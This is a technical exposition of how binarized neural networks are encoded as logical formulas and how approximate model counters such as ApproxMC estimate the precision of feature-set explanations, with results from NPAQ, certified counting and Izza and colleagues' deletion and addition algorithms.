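Baluta and colleagues use the condition that x1 and x3 are both true as an example. A sorting circuit for two literals has an output y1 for "at least one is true" and an output y2 for "both are true". When x1 and x3 are both true, a common translation requires y2 to be true but allows y1 to be either true or false. A SAT solver still correctly reports that the condition can hold, but the formula has two satisfying assignments, one for each value of y1, although only one input meets the condition.

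Ten free variables would multiply the count for an input by 1,024. This factor generally differs between inputs, so it does not cancel in a ratio. In the small network, if one of the three inputs that keep the output were counted twice, the precision of {3} would be 4/5 instead of 3/4.

One remedy is to define every auxiliary variable with "exactly when" instead of "only if". The input then determines all the other variables, so each input extends to exactly one assignment. The sequential counter above has this property.

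The other remedy is *projected counting*, which counts the different assignments to the input variables that extend to at least one satisfying assignment. In the example, both assignments have x1 = x3 = 1, so they count once. Baluta and colleagues prove that the projected count is correct if every input that meets the original condition extends to a satisfying assignment and every satisfying assignment contains an input that meets that condition. The combined formula meets both requirements if the translation of each neuron does and the neurons do not share auxiliary variables.

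The formula must make each neuron's output variable true exactly when the neuron is on, because projection cannot correct an error in that variable. If the formula let h1 be off while two of its literals are true, a later layer could use the wrong value, and the counter would include inputs that the real network puts in another class.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues use a translation with one assignment per input, so the count would be correct without projection. They still use projection because it greatly speeds up the approximate counter.

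### What NPAQ counted

Baluta and colleagues built these steps into NPAQ, a tool that uses cardinality networks to translate a binarized network into clauses, then passes the clauses to an approximate model counter. They trained 84 networks, some on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and others on census records with 66 binary features. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 20 to 200 neurons and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters.

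NPAQ finished counting for 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97.1%) within the limit of 24 hours per formula. Translating a network took at most a minute, so nearly all the time went into counting. The largest formulas it could handle had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 came from the networks with three hidden layers.

Some queries concerned robustness to pixel flips. A network with one hidden layer mislabeled about 11% of the 5,051 images within two flips of a test image, averaged over 30 test images. It mislabeled 22% of the 75 million images exactly five flips away.

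Other queries effectively calculated precision. The researchers trained networks with a hidden trigger, a pattern of four pixels meant to force a chosen label. NPAQ then counted how many of the 2⁹⁶ images containing the trigger received that label. In one network, the trigger worked on 78% of the test images but on only 0.2% of all possible images. The precision of the four pixels is therefore high on digits but close to zero under the uniform distribution.

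### How large the formulas are

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues translated smaller networks into logical formulas to check explanations produced by Anchors. Each network had three hidden layers and an output layer, with about 25 neurons per layer.

| Data | Variables | Clauses | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (loan approval) | 21,000 | 80,000 | 83% |
| Adult (income) | 50,000 | 202,000 | 82% |
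| Recidivism (reoffending) | 75,000 | 290,000 | 63% |

Sequential counters account for most of this. A layer of 25 neurons with 25 inputs each needs about 8,000 auxiliary variables if k is around 13, with about four clauses per variable, which is close to the ratio in the table. The first layer can be much larger, because giving each category its own variable turns a dozen features into many more inputs. Doubling the width of both a layer and the one before it multiplies the number of auxiliary variables by roughly eight, since n, k and the number of neurons all double. With cardinality networks, the factor is about 6.5 at this size and falls towards four as k grows.

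### What binarizing costs

Binarizing the networks lowered accuracy only slightly on the tabular data. The accuracies in the table match those of boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for such data. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, also describe the usual loss of accuracy as slight and suggest that faster verification may justify the extra difficulty of training.

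Jia and Rinard found that binarizing a network reduced its accuracy more on photographs than on handwritten digits. They compared binarized and ordinary networks of the same design, both trained to resist small changes to the image. On MNIST digits, the binarized networks reached about 97% accuracy and the ordinary ones about 99%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 47% and 61%. But verifying the binarized networks was between 338 and 2,441 times as fast.

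The inputs can lose detail too. NPAQ's digit networks, which saw only 100 black-and-white pixels, labelled 76% to 88% of the test images correctly.

For a network already in use, a bigger problem than accuracy is that a guarantee for a binarized substitute doesn't cover the original network. If a bank's ordinary network refuses a loan, the bank can train a binarized network on the same data and explain that network's refusal. But the two networks may agree on nearly every real application and still disagree on many of the random combinations that count towards precision under the uniform distribution. The guarantee applies to the bank's decision only if the binarized network makes that decision.

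## How an approximate model counter works

Once a network is encoded as a formula, the precision of a feature set is a ratio of two counts. An approximate model counter estimates each count without listing every solution (satisfying assignment). It adds random constraints until only a few dozen solutions remain, lists those, and scales up their number to estimate the total.

### The class #P and exact counting

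Model counting belongs to *#P*, the class of problems where the task is to count the certificates for an instance of an NP problem, rather than decide whether one exists. Valiant proved in 1979 that model counting is #P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. A formula of the form "(a and b) or (c and not d)", however long, is true whenever at least one bracket is true. But one assignment can make several brackets true, and counting each satisfying assignment exactly once is also #P-complete.

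Exact counters try values for one variable at a time. For the neuron's formula, "x3 and (x1 or not x2)", setting x3 = 0 leaves no solutions. With x3 = 1 and x1 = 1, x2 can take either value, which gives two solutions. With x3 = 1 and x1 = 0, x2 has to be 0, which gives one more. Trying values this way saves work when a few of them determine whether the formula is true. If the formula splits into parts that share no variables, the counter can also save work by counting each part separately and multiplying the results.

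A fully connected network allows few such shortcuts. Every neuron in the first layer depends on all the inputs, so the counter must assign values to many inputs before the formula's truth value is determined or the formula splits into independent parts. The number of branches can therefore grow exponentially. This is a likely reason the exact counters in the previous section did so badly on binarized networks.

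Approximate counting is easier in theory than exact counting. A single exact count is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, whereas Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that an approximate count needs only random bits and polynomially many calls to a SAT solver. Their algorithm was too slow to use. In 2013, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi presented ApproxMC, the first practical approximate counter for formulas made of clauses, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*.

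### Parity constraints

A *parity constraint*, or XOR constraint, specifies whether the number of true variables in some set must be odd or even. ApproxMC draws each constraint at random, including each variable in the set with probability 1/2 and choosing odd or even with equal probability. Any given solution therefore satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, so on average half of the solutions remain.

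The neuron outputs 1 at (0,0,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). If the constraint requires an odd number of x1 and x2 to be 1, only (1,0,1) remains. If it requires an even number, the other two remain.

The m constraints have 2^m combinations of odd and even, which divide the solutions into 2^m *cells*. Choosing the parities at random picks one of these cells at random.

For projected counting, ApproxMC chooses the variables in each constraint from the input variables only. If the input is an image of 100 black-and-white pixels, a constraint covers about 50 variables, even if the formula has a million auxiliary ones. These shorter constraints are why projection speeds up the counter so much. The method needs inputs made of bits, so networks with real-valued inputs require other techniques.

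### From a small cell to an estimate

The steps below follow the version by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2016), in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference*.

1. **Set the cell limit.** Compute 1 + 9.84·(1 + ε/(1+ε))·(1 + 1/ε)². For ε = 0.8 this is 72.96, so a cell counts as small if it has at most 72 solutions.
2. **Try to count directly.** Ask a SAT solver for solutions of the original formula one at a time, each time excluding those already found. If there are at most 72, return their exact number.
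3. **Add constraints.** Otherwise, draw a list of random parity constraints and find the smallest m for which the first m constraints leave at most 72 solutions.
4. **Scale up.** If c solutions remain, the estimate is c × 2^m.
5. **Repeat.** Carry out steps 3 and 4 several times with new constraints and return the median of the estimates.

Suppose a formula has 1,000,000 solutions. After 13 constraints, about 122 remain on average, which is too many for the counter to stop. After 14, about 61 remain on average. If the cell has 58 solutions, the estimate is 58 × 16,384 = 950,272, which is 5% too low. If it has 65, the estimate is 1,064,960.

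The number of solutions ApproxMC has to list doesn't depend on how many exist or how rare they are. Suppose 2⁶⁰ of the 2⁹⁰ images that match an explanation change the output. That is about one in a billion, which is too rare for random sampling. ApproxMC adds about 54 constraints, which leave 64 solutions on average.

With C for the true count, the guarantee is

Pr[ C/(1+ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1+ε)·C ] ≥ 1 − δ.

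If a formula has a million solutions and ε = 0.8, the estimate has to lie between 555,556 and 1,800,000. The probability comes only from the random choice of constraints, so the guarantee holds for every formula, including one designed to make the counter fail.

### Why pairwise independence is enough

The estimate is good if the chosen cell has close to the average number of solutions. This would be easy to prove if each solution were placed in a cell independently of the others. But that would take separate random bits for each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments, while a parity constraint on n variables takes only n + 1 random bits.

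Parity constraints provide a weaker property, *pairwise independence*, which means that for any two different assignments, whether one satisfies the constraint gives no information about whether the other does. The two assignments differ in at least one variable, and including that variable in the set changes whether their parities match. It is included with probability 1/2, so the parities match half the time.

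Larger groups can be dependent. For example, if a parity constraint holds for three of the four assignments 00, 01, 10 and 11 to two variables, it always holds for the fourth.

Pairs are enough because the proof uses only the average and the variance of the cell's size. The average, μ = C/2^m, needs no independence at all. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances whenever every pair of terms is independent, and here this makes it at most μ. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation in terms of the variance, then gives

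Pr[ the cell's size differs from μ by at least μ·ε/(1+ε) ] ≤ (1 + 1/ε)²/μ.

For ε = 0.8 and μ = 61, the bound is 8.3%, so the cell after 14 constraints has between 34 and 88 solutions with probability at least 91.7%.

The cell limit follows from the same formula. As ε shrinks, μ must grow in proportion to (1 + 1/ε)² to keep the bound fixed. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1,299 solutions instead of 72, so greater accuracy requires many more solver calls.

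### Where the median enters

A single round can fail in several ways, because the number of constraints at which it stops is also random. For the formula with a million solutions, the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues gives these bounds at ε = 0.8:

| Constraints | Average cell | Failure | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 244 or more | the round stops this early | 1.6% |
| 13 | 122 | the estimate is too low | 4.8% |
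| 14 | 61 | the estimate is too low | 9.2% |
| 15 or more | 31 or fewer | the estimate is too low or too high | 20.3% |

Together they come to 36%. That is too high for a final answer, but it is below one half, so repetition helps. The median of nine estimates can be outside the allowed range only if at least five of them are. If each round fails with probability 0.36, this happens with probability 0.19, so nine rounds are enough for δ = 0.2. An average would be less reliable, because a single estimate that is wrong by a large factor could distort it.

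More confidence takes more rounds, and each round takes about as long as the last. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reports that ApproxMC needs 21 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. It also points out that the usual calculation is too pessimistic because it counts low and high estimates together. The median is too low only if at least half the estimates are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high.

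A new version of the counter changes the rounds so that low and high estimates are each much less likely. If a cell has very few solutions, the counter raises the number to a fixed minimum before multiplying. This cut the number of rounds to 5 for δ = 0.1 and 19 for δ = 0.001. On 1,890 benchmark formulas, the new version was four times as fast and solved 204 more within 5,000 seconds than the old one.

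The algorithm's constants can also be improved. Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, argue that the formula for the cell limit was chosen to simplify the proof, not to make the program fast. They worked out which settings keep the guarantee valid and searched among them for the fastest. Their settings made the counter 1.65 to 2.46 times as fast, depending on ε.

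### Few solver calls, but hard ones

The original ApproxMC tried one constraint, then two, then three, and drew new constraints each time. With n variables to count over, it might have to test nearly n different numbers of constraints. Its cell limit at ε = 0.8 was 52 solutions, so each test took up to 53 solver calls.

The 2016 version draws one list of constraints per round and always uses the first m of them. Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so the cell never grows as m increases. The algorithm can therefore keep doubling m until the cell is small enough and then repeatedly halve the remaining interval. With 1,000 variables, it tests on the order of 10 values of m instead of up to 1,000. It also starts each round near the m that worked in the previous one. The total number of solver calls is proportional to log n · log(1/δ)/ε².

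Cells for different values of m share constraints, so they are no longer independent. The proof still works because the probabilities of different failures can be added whether or not the failures are independent.

On one benchmark formula with 16,466 variables, the number of solver calls fell from 23,321 to 2,207, and the time from 2,036 seconds to 193.

But a single SAT call can still take exponential time, and long parity constraints make SAT problems harder. A parity constraint on 50 variables takes 2⁴⁹ clauses if written directly. Soos and Meel (2019) found in *BIRD* that the 2016 version spent more than 99.99% of its time in the SAT solver.

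Their solver cuts each long parity constraint into short ones linked by auxiliary variables and writes those as clauses, which it can simplify like any others. It then recovers the parity constraints from the simplified clauses and solves them as a system of linear equations by elimination. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, the counter solved 1,140 of 1,896 benchmark formulas, up from 492. An exact counter solved 1,001. Soos and Meel describe this as the first time an approximate counter had beaten an exact one over a whole benchmark set.

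### Guaranteed and observed error

At the usual setting of ε = 0.8, the guarantee allows an estimate 80% above the true count. In practice the errors are much smaller. Soos and Meel compared their counter's estimates with exact counts and found a mean error of 0.038, which Narodytska and colleagues quote as 0.037. Two earlier evaluations of ApproxMC gave similar figures, 0.033 in 2013 and 0.021 in 2016, although each averaged the errors differently.

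One reason for the gap is that Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst distribution with a given variance, and real cell sizes fall far from the average less often than that. In the example with a million solutions, the standard deviation of the cell's size after 14 constraints is at most 8, or 13% of the average. The median of several rounds is usually closer to the true count than the estimate from a single round.

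The observed figure is a mean, so some errors were larger, and it does not guarantee a limit on the error for the next formula. It also covers only formulas that an exact counter could finish. Users need an approximate counter for the other formulas, where nobody can measure the error.

Narodytska and colleagues estimated precision by dividing one approximate count by another, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 for each. The guarantee allows each count to be off by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio can be off by a factor of 3.24, and the probability that both counts are within their limits may be as low as 60%. The researchers relied instead on observed accuracy, after finding in preliminary experiments that the ratios were about as accurate as single counts. On census data, the precision reported by Anchors, about 0.99, differed from their own estimate by 0.34 on average. That result is plausible, but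 the formal guarantee alone is too weak to establish it.

### Checking the algorithm and the program

The guarantee also assumes that the proof is correct and that the program follows the algorithm. ApproxMC and its solver are heavily optimised, and users can't check a count the way they can check a satisfying assignment, by putting it into the formula.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, addressed both assumptions. They proved the guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. They found that one bound in the original published proof needs ε ≤ 1, a condition that proof had left out. The usual setting, ε = 0.8, meets this condition.

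For the program, they made the counter write a *certificate* of each run, which a separate, verified checker examines. For every round, the certificate gives the number of constraints m and two lists of solutions. At ε = 0.8, the checker confirms that

- at least 73 different solutions satisfy the formula and the first m − 1 constraints, so the round did not stop too late;
- the solutions listed for m constraints are valid, different from each other and at most 72 in number;
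- no other solution satisfies those m constraints.

The last check is difficult because it requires a proof that the formula has no solutions other than those listed. A second verified program checks that proof. But each round needs only one such proof, however many variables the formula has, because the check doesn't depend on how the counter found m. In a small example with nine rounds, the certificate supports an estimate of 184 for a formula with 180 solutions.

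No certificate can show that the constraints were random. A faulty counter could pick constraints that lead to a wrong estimate and still produce a certificate that accurately records the run. A trusted external source therefore supplies the random bits to both the counter and the checker. The probability that the checker accepts a count outside the allowed range is then at most δ, even if the counter has many bugs.

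A certified count can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the run followed the algorithm. The certificate is valid even if the randomly drawn constraints happen to give a bad estimate.

The work uncovered several errors that neither the developers nor the users of ApproxMC had reported. The solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its routine tests could not find. The random bits were slightly biased, and some starting values sent the program into an endless loop. The developers have fixed all of these errors. On a set of 1,896 benchmark formulas, the checker certified 84.7% of the runs that had produced a certificate, within the same time and memory limits as the counter.

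### Certified counts for binarized networks

This approach mostly failed on neural networks. When Yang and colleagues ran it on 960 queries about binarized networks, the counter finished 663, but the checker could certify only 41. The cause was the auxiliary variables that the translation into clauses adds, because a certificate has to give the value of every variable in every solution it lists. Nine rounds involve roughly a thousand solutions, so the certificate for a formula with a million variables has to list about a billion values.

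Yang and colleagues removed the auxiliary variables by building the at-least-k rule for a neuron into every part of the system, including the solver, the proofs and the verified checker. For example, the hidden neuron h1 from the previous section is on exactly when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true, so if h1 is off, x1 and x3 cannot both be true. The new proof format states this conclusion in a single step, which the checker confirms by counting literals. Yang and colleagues also extended the Isabelle/HOL proof to formulas that contain such rules.

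Each tool had 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory per query, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

| Of 960 counting queries | Network as clauses | Native neuron rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count finished, with certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Count fully certified | 41 (4%) | 827 (86%) |

On the queries that both systems certified, the new one was on average 218 times as fast at counting and checking combined. There were at most 41 such queries, presumably among the easiest for the older system, so the average is weak evidence about the other 919. The rise from 41 to 827 certified queries is the stronger result. Writing certificates adds work, since the same counter finished 868 queries without them.

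Another test used yes-or-no queries. For 125 of the 960 formulas, no input changes the class, and the task was to prove this within 500 seconds. The new system produced a certified proof for 124 of them, and the best alternative for 77. On the formulas both certified, the new system was nine times as fast.

The networks were small. Yang and colleagues don't list their sizes, but the queries come from a robustness benchmark by Baluta and colleagues in which the largest network had 51,410 parameters. Yang and colleagues say that earlier methods of this kind could handle only toy-sized networks, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

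Certification was useful here too, because it exposed a bug that ordinary tests would probably have missed. When a neuron's output was false, the new solver rewrote the neuron's rule but didn't update the records it used to track the rule's literals, so it drew wrong conclusions. The researchers found the bug when they ran the benchmark queries through the checker.

Two sources of error remain. The certificate starts from the formula, so the checker would not detect a mistake in translating the network into it. Also, δ = 0.2 applies to each query separately, so over 960 queries the guarantee allows up to 192 certified counts, on average, to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.8. The errors observed on other formulas suggest that the real number is much lower. A search for an explanation calls the counter once for each feature set it tests, so it needs a smaller δ and therefore more rounds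 per count.

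## Finding an explanation with a model counter

The deletion algorithm for exact explanations uses a verifier to check whether a smaller feature set still determines the output. Izza and colleagues replace this yes-or-no check with a count. Their algorithm frees one feature at a time, estimates what share of matching inputs keep the same class, and fixes the feature again if that share falls below the threshold T.

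### The algorithm line by line

1. **Start.** Set S to all n features, or to the features of an exact explanation.
2. **Order.** For each feature in S, estimate how many inputs would keep the class f(x) if that feature were free too. Put the features whose removal does the least harm first.
3. **Free a feature.** Take the next feature i and delete the clause that fixes its value from the network's formula.
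4. **Count.** Use the approximate model counter, with error probability δ/n, to estimate how many inputs have the class f(x) and agree with x on S without i.
5. **Divide.** Divide the estimate by the number of *completions*, which are all the inputs that agree with x on S without i. With k free Boolean features, there are 2^k of them.
6. **Decide.** If the result is at least T, remove i from S. Otherwise keep it.
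7. **Stop.** Return S when every feature has had one turn.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, work through a run of the same algorithm on a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one weight per feature value much as a single neuron does. It has five yes-or-no features, each recording whether a listener likes a certain radio station. For one listener, {1,2,5} is an exact explanation. With T = 0.85, the run goes as follows:

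| Test | Features still fixed | Inputs that keep the class | Completions | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | {1,2,5} | 4 | 4 | 1 | |
| free 1 | {2,5} | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | feature 1 stays |
| free 2 | {1,5} | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | feature 2 goes |
| free 5 | {1} | 9 | 16 | 0.5625 | feature 5 stays |

The algorithm returns {1,5}. Freeing a feature never reduces the number of inputs that keep the class, because every earlier completion is still included. Precision can fall or rise, however, because the total number of completions doubles with each freed feature.

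For this kind of classifier the counts can be exact. The program computes them by filling in, row by row, a table of how many ways the first k features can add up to at most r. On a data set about mushrooms, explanations shrank from 10.7 features to 5.1 at T = 0.95, with an average precision of 0.965, and took about a second each. The counts had no tolerance or chance of error, but the researchers had first rounded the classifier's weights to three decimal places. For a network with a hidden layer, such a table would be unmanageably large, so Izza and colleagues used approximate counts.

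### Where to start

Starting from an exact explanation avoids most of the counting. For the digit networks below, a solver finds an exact explanation in half a second. That explanation contains about 30 of the 784 pixels, so the algorithm needs about 30 counts instead of 784.

The starting point also affects the order of the tests. If all features are fixed and Boolean, freeing one leaves only two completions, so step 2 gives every feature a score of 1 or 2, and most features in a large image would tie. If the algorithm starts from an exact explanation of 30 pixels, 754 pixels are already free, and the scores can distinguish much more finely between the 30 fixed pixels.

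The drawback is that the algorithm can now find only subsets of that one exact explanation. For example, if a network outputs 1 exactly when "(x2 and x3) or (x1 and (x4 or x5))" is true, the only subset-minimal exact explanation for the input (1,1,1,0,0) is {2,3}. At T = 0.8 the algorithm can't remove either feature, because {2} and {3} each have a precision of 11/16, or 0.69. It therefore misses the shorter explanation {1}, which has a precision of 13/16, or 0.81. A run that starts from all five features and tests them in the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 finds {1}.

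### One error probability for many tests

The algorithm runs up to n tests, and a single overestimate can make it accept a set whose precision is too low. It therefore limits each test's error probability to δ/n. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any test goes wrong is at most n × δ/n = δ.

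The bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, which matters because the result of one test determines which set is tested next. The counter draws new random constraints for every test, so its error probability stays below δ/n whichever set it receives.

Dividing δ among many tests increases the work per count only modestly. If a total of δ = 0.1 has to cover 100 tests, each needs δ = 0.001. With the improved counter that Yang and Meel presented in 2023, this raises the number of rounds per count from 5 to 19.

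Errors in step 2 do not weaken the guarantee, because a bad order can only make the explanation longer. Izza and colleagues therefore use quick random sampling to choose the order and use the model counter only for the tests.

### One pass or several

One pass does not guarantee a locally minimal set, although Izza and colleagues describe the returned set that way. For the neuron at T = 0.7, the pass in the order 1, 2, 3 ended with {1,3}. A second pass frees feature 1 but keeps feature 3, because the precision without it would be only 3/8, and so returns {3}.

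For a single neuron, starting from a subset-minimal exact explanation solves the problem. Such an explanation contains only features that support the output, because a feature that counts against the output can always be freed. Removing supporting features never raises the precision of the remaining explanation, so a feature that fails its test once would also fail later. Starting from {1,3}, one pass finds {3} whichever feature it tests first.

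A hidden layer can break this argument. Suppose a bank's network approves all card payments except those with a foreign card in a domestic shop and those with a domestic card in one blacklisted country. The card's country and the shop's country each take one of ten equally likely values. For a domestic card in a domestic shop, the exact explanation needs both features. Now take T = 0.85 and test the card first:

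- Freeing the card's country leaves only the shop's, with a precision of 0.1, so the card's country stays.
- Freeing the shop's country leaves only the card's, with a precision of 0.9, so the shop's country goes.

The pass leaves only the card's country in the explanation. But the network approves 90 of the 100 possible payments, so the empty set also has a precision of 0.9 and the card's country is superfluous. Testing the shop first, the order step 2 would give, avoids the mistake here. With more features, the best order can change as features become free, so sorting them once at the start doesn't guarantee an explanation without superfluous features.

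The remedy is to keep making passes until one removes nothing. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) proves that this works for deleting steps from a chain of reasoning, and the proof carries over to features. Each removal makes the set smaller, so the process has to end, and it ends only when no single feature can be removed. Starting from 29 features, this takes at most 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 tests, so δ has to be divided by 435 instead of 29.

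If the counts are accurate, a single pass still returns a set that reaches T and is no larger than the exact explanation it started from. Every feature tested after the last removal is also certain to be necessary, because S didn't change after that test. A second pass therefore only has to retest the features the first pass kept before its last removal.

Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that this algorithm and its predecessors don't limit how much larger the set can be than the smallest one.

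### What the tolerance means near the threshold

Izza and colleagues' guarantee of a precision of at least T − ε can promise very little, depending on what the counter counts.

Let M be the number of completions and K the number that keep the class, so that the precision is K/M. The counter's estimate is at most (1+ε)·K, unless it errs. If the estimate divided by M is at least T, then

K/M ≥ T/(1+ε).

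The sharper bound is never lower than T − ε, so the stated bound is correct. With T = 0.99 and the counter's usual setting of ε = 0.8, the stated bound is 0.19 and the sharper one is 0.55, so a set that passes the test could have a true precision of 55%.

The same counter gives a far better guarantee if it counts the *failures*, the completions that change the class. Only one clause of the formula changes, to require a different class. If the estimated share of failures is q, the true share is at most (1+ε)·q. With ε = 0.8 and q = 0.01, at most 1.8% of the completions are failures, so the precision is at least 0.982.

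This is because the counter's error is a percentage of the share it counts. An error of 80% is very large on a share of 0.99, but less than one percentage point on a share of 0.01. The table compares the two methods. Its last column gives the number of solutions the counter may have to list in each round, calculated with the formula in the previous section.

| ε | Precision ensured if successes are estimated at 0.99 | Precision ensured if failures are estimated at 0.01 | Solutions to list per round, at most |
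|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.982 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.989 | 1,299 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.9899 | about 101,000 |

A program that counts successes needs an ε below 0.01 to match the guarantee that counting failures gives at ε = 0.8, so it needs more than a thousand times as many solutions per round.

A bank that must guarantee a precision of at least 0.99 can accept a set of features only if its estimated share of failures is at most 0.01/1.8, or 0.56%. A set with a true failure share below 0.31% always passes this test unless the counter errs. A set with a share between 0.31% and 1% may be rejected even though it meets the requirement, and the explanation then keeps a feature it could have dropped.

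Counting failures also helps early in the search, when the count may be exact. An exact explanation has no failures, and the first sets after it may have few. If a set has at most 72, the counter lists them all.

For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and Marques-Silva wrote precision as one minus the share of failures, but with exact counts it makes no difference whether one counts failures or successes. In the algorithm for networks, Izza and colleagues count the successes. They don't report the ε and δ that they gave the counter. The "maximum tolerance" of 0.01 in the captions of their results is 1 − T, the share of exceptions that the user allows, not the counter's ε.

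This leaves some doubt about their results at T = 0.99. In Soos and Meel's tests on other formulas, the counter's average error was about 4% at ε = 0.8. A 4% overestimate would let a set with a precision of 0.955 pass, and a 4% underestimate would reject one with 0.999. Unless ε was much smaller, the counts could not reliably distinguish a precision of 0.99 from 0.96. The search also favours overestimates, because a feature removed after one is never restored.

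### Experiments on digit networks

Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on their binarized digit networks, with ApproxMC-PB as the counter. They allowed up to 120 seconds for each count and 600 seconds for each explanation, using a desktop processor and 4 GB of memory. They don't give the sizes of the networks.

An early version of the paper covers nine pairs of digits, with 100 images for each. It also contains a second algorithm, which starts with an empty set and adds features instead of deleting them. All the probabilistic explanations use T = 0.99.

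| Digits | Exact: pixels | Exact: time | Deletion: pixels | Deletion: time | Deletion: timeouts | Addition: pixels | Addition: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 27.6 | 0.81 s | 14.7 | 460 s | 79 | 8.8 | 87 s |
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 s | 10.1 | 345 s | 11 | 9.7 | 86 s |
| 1 and 3 | 33.1 | 0.57 s | 18.8 | 284 s | 48 | 13.3 | 115 s |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 0.52 s | 9.0 | 126 s | 0 | 8.9 | 64 s |
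| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 0.50 s | 12.5 | 150 s | 0 | 12.5 | 88 s |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 s | 12.0 | 28 s | 0 | 12.2 | 43 s |
| 2 and 8 | 29.6 | 0.48 s | 12.6 | 169 s | 0 | 12.6 | 89 s |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 0.48 s | 11.8 | 118 s | 0 | 11.9 | 82 s |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 0.47 s | 9.8 | 88 s | 0 | 9.9 | 63 s |

The later version reports seven of these tasks and leaves out the two with the most timeouts, 0 vs. 1 and 1 vs. 3. On the seven, the deletion algorithm shortened the explanations by 35% to 65%, but the running time rose from about half a second to between 28 and 345 seconds. Of the 700 runs, 11 hit the time limit, all on 0 vs. 8. Including the two omitted tasks, 138 of 900 runs hit the limit.

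The average times probably cover only the runs that finished. For 0 and 1, counting each of the 79 runs that timed out as 600 seconds would alone have brought the average to 474 seconds, more than the 460 reported. For 0 and 8, counting timeouts the same way would raise the average from 345 to about 373 seconds.

Counting must take nearly all of this time. If the runs for 0 and 8 started from the exact explanations, as Izza and colleagues recommend, each run needed about 29 counts, so each count took about 12 seconds.

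The table of results for the networks gives the length of the explanations but not their measured precision, which the table for random forests includes. A separate check of each returned set, by sampling or by counting failures, would have shown whether its precision reached 0.99.

### Adding features instead of deleting them

The second algorithm starts with no features fixed. At each step it fixes the feature that most increases the precision, which is the proportion of matching inputs with the right class, and it stops as soon as the precision reaches T. It can also choose only from the features in an exact explanation.

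This algorithm finished on all 900 images. It was faster than deletion on every task except 2 and 6, and its explanations were about as short or shorter. It is faster mainly because it stops early. If ten pixels are enough, it runs about ten counts, while deletion tests every pixel of the exact explanation. The difference in length was greatest on the two tasks with the most timeouts, where the averages for deletion may cover a different selection of images.

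Stopping early can also leave a superfluous feature in the explanation, because a feature that looked best at the start may not be needed once others are added. This happens in the network that outputs 1 when "(x2 and x3) or (x1 and (x4 or x5))" is true, again with the input (1,1,1,0,0), T = 0.95 and a free choice among all five features. The algorithm first picks feature 1, which has the highest precision of any single feature (0.81). It then adds feature 2 (0.88) and feature 3 (1.00), and returns {1,2,3}, although {2,3} is already an exact explanation. A deletion pass over the three returned features would remove feature 1 but require three more counts.

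### Random forests and decision trees

Izza and colleagues also explained random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many decision trees. They used 17 public data sets and T = 0.95, and estimated precision by sampling instead of counting. The average time per explanation was at most 4.8 seconds on every data set.

Explanations became shorter on 15 of the 17 data sets. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, their length fell from 12.3 features to 3.2. On radar measurements with 34 features, it fell from 21.5 to 2.9. The average precision was at least 0.96 on every data set.

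One of the two exceptions was a parity function, where the class depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. If any of these bits is free, the class is right only half the time. Every set of fixed bits therefore gives the class a probability of either 1 or one half, so lowering T from 1 to 0.95 doesn't allow a smaller explanation.

In these tests, the addition algorithm's explanations averaged 10.1 features on the credit data and 18.2 on the radar data when it added features in their original order. When it chose the best remaining feature at each step, they averaged 3.2 and 2.9. Most of the reduction therefore came from the order, and the lower threshold alone achieved little.

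For decision trees, one-pass deletion runs in polynomial time. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) had already used it for trees and naive Bayes classifiers. Izza and colleagues compared their explanations for trees with the smallest ones and found the lengths almost equal, but the paper's text contradicts its table on which method was faster. Subercaseaux and colleagues say the approach is much faster than the exact search by Arenas and colleagues, but they did not run the comparison themselves.

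### When counting is worth its cost

In preliminary tests, Izza and colleagues found that sampling and counting gave similar results at thresholds up to 0.97, but sampling was much faster. They recommend counting for thresholds around 0.99. They argue that limiting the error to a factor of 1+ε is a stronger guarantee than the ±ε that sampling provides. This is true for the same ε, but the two limits are almost the same when the precision is close to 1. At a precision of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, both allow estimates from 0.98 to 1.00.

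The factor is useful for exceptions too rare to find by sampling. If the counter estimates one failure in a billion at ε = 0.8, the true share is below two in a billion, unless the estimate is off by more than the guaranteed factor.

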